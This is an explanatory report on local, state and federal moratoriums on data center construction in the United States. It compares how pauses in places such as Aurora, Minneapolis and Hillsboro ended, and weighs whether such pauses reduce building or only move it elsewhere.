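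Nicole Keway Biber of the environmental group Clean Water Action listed conditions for projects, such as stronger noise rules, money set aside for eventual demolition and an end to confidentiality agreements. She said it would be "good" if those conditions drove a developer away.

Jeremy Garza, the only council member to vote no, asked why Lansing was singling out data centers when other businesses also make noise and use water. Noise and water rules for all businesses would address part of his objection, but the city would still need to decide where something as large as a data center could go.

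The pause did little immediate harm to Brown's members, because the AI company Deep Green had withdrawn its plan for a downtown data center in April. They would lose work only if another developer were ready to build before the moratorium expires on January 25, 2027, or chose a different city because of it.

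## What earlier pauses led to, and how many places have them

Lansing's council said it would use its six-month pause to write regulations. Other local governments made the same promise earlier, and some of their pauses have now reached their end dates. A few governments adopted rules on time, but more extended their pauses by another year or two. Minneapolis's pause expired with nothing to replace it.

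### Groton and Aurora, Illinois

The oldest of these pauses was in Groton, Connecticut. In March 2022 the town council rejected a tax agreement with NE Edge, which wanted to build two data centers of 250,000 square feet each. In June the planning and zoning commission put a one-year pause on applications for data centers larger than 5,000 square feet. According to CT Examiner's *Groton Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers*, the town's zoning official had found that other places commonly exempted anything smaller. Staff also worried that without a threshold, the pause would prevent the town hall from adding a server.

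A consultant recommended regulating data centers of 10,000 square feet or more and keeping them in light industrial zones. In 2023 the commission chose a cap of 12,500 square feet, a twentieth of the size of each NE Edge building. Commission member Susan Sutherland said the largest data center in a survey of local businesses was Pfizer's, at about 12,000 square feet, Data Center Dynamics reported. The commission based its cap on that data center, but the town's zoning doesn't apply to Pfizer, whose site is in the separately zoned City of Groton. An employer in the town that needed more than 12,500 square feet would have to ask for a rule change.

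Aurora, Illinois, wrote much more detailed rules in half the time. Its council adopted a 180-day pause on September 25, 2025, and approved the new rules on March 25, 2026, just as the pause ran out. The city had treated data centers as warehouses under its zoning rules, and neighbors of existing data centers had complained. Four senior officials led the work and had three months to report back to the council's committees.

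Every new data center in Aurora now needs a public hearing and the council's approval, according to the City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026). Developers must submit water, energy and sound studies, and the city checks the sound levels before it lets a building open. The rules prohibit evaporative cooling and small nuclear reactors. Both new and existing data centers must report their energy and water use each year and test no more than two backup generators at a time.

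Developers can meet the renewable energy rule without generating any renewable power. They must install either on-site renewable power equal to 25 percent of peak load or batteries that can supply 50 percent of peak load for 15 minutes. For a 100 MW data center, that means 25 MW of solar panels, which would cover roughly 125 to 175 acres, or 12.5 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would fit in a small yard. Most developers will presumably choose the batteries, which could help the grid through a brief shortage.

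Aurora had planners, lawyers and sustainability staff to assign to the job. Cromwell has the same six months and far fewer employees.

### Cleveland, Minneapolis and Hillsboro

Three larger cities had pauses that were due to end in the fall of 2026.

Cleveland's pause lasted three months, through October 16, and covered new stand-alone data centers and expansions of existing ones. The city had no hyperscale data centers at the time. The council could extend the pause once, by up to three months (City of Cleveland, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers*). Four days before it was due to expire, a council member said the city needed 90 more days to draft regulations (Castele, 2026, *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers*). By October 14, the council was set to extend it into early 2027 (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Set to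 Extend Data Center Moratorium to Early 2027*). That would use up the only extension the city had described, making mid-January the practical deadline for new rules.

#### A veto in Minneapolis

The Minneapolis City Council voted 7–5 in June to pause new data centers in most of the city until November 21. It exempted downtown data centers of up to 350,000 square feet, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium*. Supporters of the exemption hoped data centers would fill vacant office towers and support the tax base. Adam Duininck, who heads the Downtown Council, a business group, said the data centers it had in mind would draw about 10 or 20 MW.

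City staff then drafted regulations that Mayor Jacob Frey was willing to sign. But on November 12 the council added a requirement that it vote on every new data center, and passed the amended ordinance 7–6. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026) described this as a compromise with members who wanted a complete ban. The ordinance also limited new data centers to existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts. Councilmember Aurin Chowdhury said separate votes would let the council consider each data center's purpose, such as AI surveillance.

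Frey vetoed the ordinance, arguing that case-by-case votes would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a "de facto ban." On November 20, the council failed to get the nine of 13 votes it needed to override him (MPR News, *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month*, 2026). The pause ended without new rules (McBride, *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*, 2026).

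Aurora, Illinois, also requires a council vote on every new data center, and its mayor called the rules historic, so a council vote isn't necessarily a ban. Frey's objection is stronger if the council can refuse a project for any reason than if it has to apply written standards, as councils normally do with conditional uses. The seven members who wanted more control were left for at least a month without the staff's rules, which Frey had called among the strictest in the country.

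The Minneapolis City Council took a step to speed up a replacement for the data center ordinance the mayor rejected, according to CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step*. The title of a CBS video describes a new deal that would allow data centers only downtown, cap their size and drop the separate council votes. The planning commission will hold a hearing on December 14, and the council will vote on December 17.

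The gap of nearly four weeks is less risky than it would be in Connecticut, where a developer who files a complete application can lock in the rules in force at the time. Minnesota gives cities 60 days to decide most zoning applications, and its courts usually apply the rules in force when the city decides. A developer who filed on the first Monday after the lapse probably couldn't force a decision before the council's vote, though one who needed only a building permit might move faster.

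#### Hillsboro's two phases

Hillsboro, a center of Oregon's technology industry west of Portland, was the first city in the state to stop taking land use applications for data centers, according to *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026). Its 120-day pause ran from July 27 to November 24.

Hillsboro split the work into rules on where data centers may go, due in the fall, and design and environmental standards, due in 2027. It reassigned staff to meet the first deadline and warned that this might slow housing projects. In *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026), the city also told residents to expect the first draft only 24 hours before the planning commission discussed it. Few residents could study a zoning draft properly in a day, but they had later chances to comment.

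The Hillsboro council unanimously adopted the location rules in October, Focal News' *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026) reported. The council scheduled a vote for November 17 on extending the pause to late May 2027 so that staff could finish the remaining rules. If the council let the pause end, Hillsboro would still have some new rules in place, unlike Minneapolis.

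Hillsboro was also unusually frank in its legal findings, where it said there were enough questions about data centers to justify a study but did not conclude that they harm the city. A California city with the same findings would probably lose in court, judging by the Imperial County ruling, because the state's emergency statute requires a finding of an immediate threat.

### Most pauses get longer

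Many other councils extended their pauses when they were due to end. In Bloomington, Illinois, the council voted unanimously to extend its pause on projects above 5 MW for two more years, even though the planning commission had already held two long hearings on draft regulations (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years*).

Charlotte's council also voted unanimously to extend its pause. WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026) reported that members said they were waiting for several things, mainly state action.

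Some California councils have used most or all of the time the law allows. Palm Springs added 22 months and 15 days to its first 45 days, for a total of two years (Ramirez, 2026, *Palm Springs Extends Data Center Moratorium To 2 Years*). The state's emergency zoning statute permits this single long extension if the council gave notice and held a hearing before its first vote. Indio extended its pause by up to a year to give staff time to draft a citywide ban (Ramirez, 2026, *Indio Extends Data Center Moratorium For Up To 1 Year*). A developer could argue that Indio made its decision before finishing any study, though the city could reply that it also needs time to write a ban.

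Public interest can fade once a pause is in force. In June, few residents came to a hearing on a second 180-day pause in Lordstown, Ohio, and only one spoke, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown extends data center moratorium* (2026). Tribune Chronicle's *Niles passes data center moratorium extension* (2026) reported that Niles, in the same county, extended its pause on November 4. Reno, Nevada, extended its pause to August 2027 but will end it sooner if new rules are ready, according to Solis (2026) in *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium, promises effort is not political*. CBS News' *Patterson extends data center moratorium through July 2027* reported that Patterson, in California's Central Valley, extended its pause by nearly a year to develop its rules.

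| Place | First pause | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groton, Connecticut | One year, from 2022 | Cap of 12,500 square feet | New rules |
| Aurora, Illinois | 180 days, from September 2025 | Council approval and performance standards | New rules |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | 120 days, to November 24 | Location rules in October; vote scheduled on six more months | New rules in part; extension proposed |
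| Oakley, California | Adopted in April 2026 | Ban passed its first vote in November | Ban, if the second vote passes |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | Five months, to November 21 | Mayor vetoed the new rules | Lapse |
| Cleveland, Ohio | Three months, to October 16 | Council set to extend to early 2027 | Extension expected |
| Bloomington, Illinois | Projects above 5 MW | Two more years | Extension |
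| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days, from June 8 | Waiting mainly for the state | Extension |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 180 days, to July 4 | 180 more days | Extension |
| Niles, Ohio | Temporary pause on permits | Extended November 4 | Extension |
| Reno, Nevada | Temporary pause | To August 31, 2027, or until new rules | Extension |
| Patterson, California | Temporary pause | Through July 2027 | Extension |
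| Palm Springs, California | 45 days | Two years in total | Extension |
| Indio, California | Emergency pause | Up to one more year | Extension; ban planned |

Eight of these 14 places had voted for an extension, and Cleveland was about to. The true share could be lower, because local newspapers are more likely to report a vote to extend a pause than a pause that expires. Still, the table gives reason to doubt that a pause will end on its first end date. Extensions also increase the legal risk, since the Supreme Court suggested in *Tahoe-Sierra* that pauses of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

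A government can also adopt permanent limits without a pause. On October 28, at a ten-minute special session, the town council of Oro Valley, Arizona, voted 7–0 to exclude stand-alone data centers from all its zoning districts. The council set aside the planning commission's advice to allow some as conditional uses, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley bans standalone data centers, sets aside permit approach for now* (2026). Businesses can still have a data center as a secondary part of another use. Like East Lyme, Connecticut, Oro Valley adopted its ban before doing a study, though the motion left later councils free to study the benefits and reconsider.

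### Why the counts differ

The United States has no official national register of data center moratoriums. Researchers, campaigners and law firms keep their own lists, and each decides what to include.

The inventory that includes *Connecticut Moratoria* is meant to record every local moratorium on infrastructure, including battery storage, along with its legal basis and what prompted it. It counts pauses that have ended and ones that a town has only proposed. By that count, two Connecticut towns had considered a pause, but neither had one in force at the time.

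Lists also go out of date quickly. By early December, at least Morris, Trumbull and Cromwell had pauses in force, and East Lyme had its ban. This rise from zero to three pauses in well under a year is better evidence of the spread than a comparison of two national totals, because both counts use the same definition and cover the same state.

The number of pauses in Oregon depends on what counts as a moratorium. Hillsboro has a formal one. Hood River's council renewed what the local paper's headline called a pause, but Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* describes the resolution as "largely symbolic." Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, decided against a moratorium and drafted a resolution instead, according to Megaw's *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now* (2026). The governor has also paused some state permits. A list limited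 to formal local moratoriums would include only Hillsboro of these four, while a list compiled from headlines could easily include three.

Some lists, such as the law firm Napoli Shkolnik's, combine bans with moratoriums. Others may count partial pauses, such as the one in Minneapolis, which left much of downtown open. Any count of places also gives Lordstown, a village of about 3,300 people, the same weight as Charlotte, which has more than 900,000. The totals are useful for following a trend if the compiler's rules stay the same, but they are a poor measure of how much land is closed to data centers and are even less reliable for estimating how many megawatts developers would have built there.

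### The ballot measures of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local measures on ballots in 10 states in November 2026 that would restrict data center construction in various ways, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Many of the measures were in small towns. If CNBC's total includes all eight Maine towns that O'Connor described, they make up about a fifth of it.

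The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people just north of Fargo, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Applied Digital began work on a 280 MW campus there in 2025, so voters were considering a large project already under way and the tax revenue they might expect from it. That may have helped the industry win, but one small town is weak evidence that it did.

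Capital B's headline says that voters rejected projects, but many of the measures did things like pause future applications or change the zoning code. A project with a vested right could proceed despite them. The number of wins is therefore a better indication of voters' opinions than of how many data centers they stopped.

The near-sweep also makes public opinion look more one-sided than it is. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized or where officials expect them to pass. A town that welcomes data centers has little reason to vote on them. In Heatmap Pro's 2025 poll, about as many voters said they would support a data center near their home as said they would oppose one.

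Opposition may have strengthened since then. A fall 2026 poll for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) found that nearly two-thirds of the state's likely voters favored a temporary ban, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). But the two polls asked different questions, and people who would eventually accept a data center might still want officials to write rules first.

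### Do pauses reduce building or move it?

Local opposition stops some projects. Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 data centers that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Of the $64 billion in projects that Data Center Watch linked to local resistance, opponents had blocked about $18 billion and only delayed the rest.

These numbers measure opposition in general rather than pauses. In Minneapolis, a developer dropped a plan to buy the former Star Tribune printing plant, next to apartment buildings in the North Loop, after a public backlash. The city's pause may not have applied there, since it exempted many downtown data centers. Vantage left its Aurora, Colorado, site around the time the council agreed to a pause, and Nottingham's developer withdrew months before the town voted.

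Counts of canceled projects also don't show what the companies did next. A cloud company that needs 200 MW of computing still needs it after one town refuses. If it builds in the next county, the first town's residents avoid the noise and exhaust, but the country has just as many data centers. San Jose officials openly hoped to attract projects that Santa Clara had turned away. A project that moves can therefore appear as canceled on one list and as a new proposal on another.

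Groton's is the only one of these pauses old enough to follow for several years. While it was in force, NE Edge filed plans for a 1.5-million-square-foot campus at the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, less than 15 miles from its Groton site, and offered $230 million over 30 years in place of property taxes. The company also proposed a 980,000-square-foot building in Bozrah. Opposition in Groton thus seems to have led the company to propose projects in other towns, but no data center of that size was operating in Connecticut by late 2026.

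It is also hard to know whether a pause stopped a building. Some of the space that Groton kept out, for example, might never have been built anywhere. Thomas Quinn, who co-founded NE Edge, had earlier led a firm that won approval for a site in Montville in 2019 but never broke ground. He then launched GotSpace Data Partners. Bozrah and Wallingford rejected its plans, partly because of doubts about the company's stability. Data Center Dynamics reported that GotSpace was later suing NE Edge for $30 billion.

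A national company with money and many possible sites is more likely to respond to a local pause by building elsewhere than by building less. Goldman (2026), in *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide*, puts the industry's spending on AI infrastructure in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But a developer that moves may lose its place in line for a grid connection, and a site with enough power and land isn't easy to replace. If many places in one region adopt restrictions at once, as in western Massachusetts, developers may have to leave the region or build less.

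The available evidence doesn't show how large either effect is. Most of the pauses began in 2026 and large data centers take years to build, so a drop in construction wouldn't be visible yet. A good test would compare construction in places with pauses, in their neighbors, and in similar places farther away. If construction fell in the places with pauses and rose by the same amount in their neighbors, the pauses would only have moved it.

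Moving a project can also leave the people near it with less control, especially in Texas if the new site is outside city limits.

### A town with no say in Texas

Ross, Texas, is a farming town of about 200 people north of Waco. The developer Infrakey bought 520 acres of unincorporated farmland beside it for a $10 billion data center campus with a capacity of nearly 1,000 MW. Some residents' land borders the site, but the town has no authority to stop the project or set conditions for it, and it has no power to tax.

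Lacy Lakeview, a suburb of 7,500 people seven miles to the south, is moving to annex the site and could collect up to $50 million a year in taxes, or more than $6,600 per resident. In December 2025 it signed a nonbinding agreement with Infrakey to pursue the annexation, support the company's permits and work with no other developer for 12 months. Goldman found that the two mayors, Jim Jaska of Ross and Charles Wilson of Lacy Lakeview, had known each other since Jaska coached Wilson in junior high school.

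If the annexation succeeds, Lacy Lakeview could zone the land, giving the site more local oversight than it has now. But the officials in charge would answer to voters who live miles away and stand to receive the money. Pembroke residents, across the river from Bow's old power plant, are in a similar but milder position.

If every nearby town had a veto, a small community could block a project a whole region needed. A county or state could instead require developers to notify neighboring towns, share some of the revenue and meet the same noise limits at every property line. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, has called for tighter oversight of data centers in Texas and asked lawmakers to reconsider some of the financial incentives.

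### States that overrule their towns

A state can block data centers that towns want or allow ones that towns oppose. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek stopped data centers that some local governments wanted. *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027* (Porter, 2026) reports that on September 8 she ordered state agencies to pause unapproved requests to use or buy state property for data centers through July 1, 2027. That order affected only projects that needed state land. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports that in October she also told regulators to pause environmental permits, which the industry criticized.

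The second order covers only certain air and water permits, but it reaches much further than the first because a large data center usually needs an air permit for its backup generators wherever it is built. OPB wrote that the order amounts to a statewide moratorium.

On October 20 the city council of Umatilla, in eastern Oregon, declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss." Amazon has several large campuses in the area, and the city feared losing millions of dollars in tax revenue. The declaration can't cancel Governor Kotek's order, but the council hoped to persuade her to reverse it, rally other communities that have data centers, and perhaps prepare for a lawsuit. Officials in Hillsboro welcomed the effort to slow construction.

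Only three residents spoke at the Umatilla meeting, and two had concerns about data centers. One, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the town depended too much on the industry's money. Her worry applies to a pause as much as to a downturn in AI, since either can interrupt revenue a town has already planned to spend.

Lawmakers have proposed statewide moratoriums elsewhere, including in Virginia. A statewide pause there would keep developers from moving to the next county, but it would be costly for some counties. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in places where the industry was established. New Hampshire's governor has also promised to propose a multi-year pause, though that state has few data centers.

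In West Virginia, by contrast, a 2025 state law, House Bill 2014, bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and other land use rules to large data centers that the state certifies. The host county receives 30 percent of the property tax from such a project, and most of the rest goes to the state and other counties. Its residents therefore lose the power to refuse a data center, along with most of the revenue that might have persuaded them to accept one. The New Hampshire bill to abolish local moratoriums would be milder, since towns could still use zoning to ban data centers permanently.

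The case for state control is strongest for electricity and water, because the grid and most river basins extend well beyond any town. A state can also stop developers from making towns compete to offer tax breaks. Noise, exhaust and the distance to the nearest house vary from site to site, and local officials are more likely to know about them. Minimum state standards that towns may tighten would combine state oversight with local knowledge. They wouldn't satisfy Umatilla, which wants fewer limits than its state, or a developer that wants one set of rules everywhere.

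### What Washington can do

The federal government can make data centers easier to build, although it doesn't control ordinary zoning. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. Goldman notes that the administration presents fast construction as part of its competition with China. Local zoning generally has little force on federal land, so a project there could avoid a town's moratorium. But most developers build on private land, where they need local approval.

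On November 20 the US Senate approved a bill to speed up permitting reviews and make data centers pay for energy costs, according to an MPR News headline. Faster federal reviews would mostly help projects such as power lines and pipelines, and work in wetlands. The energy provision addresses one of the few complaints that a town can't address on its own.

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause in December 2025. A national pause would prevent developers from moving between states, but not from building abroad. It would also stop projects in places that want them, such as Umatilla and Lacy Lakeview, and it would need the support of a president who wants data centers built faster.
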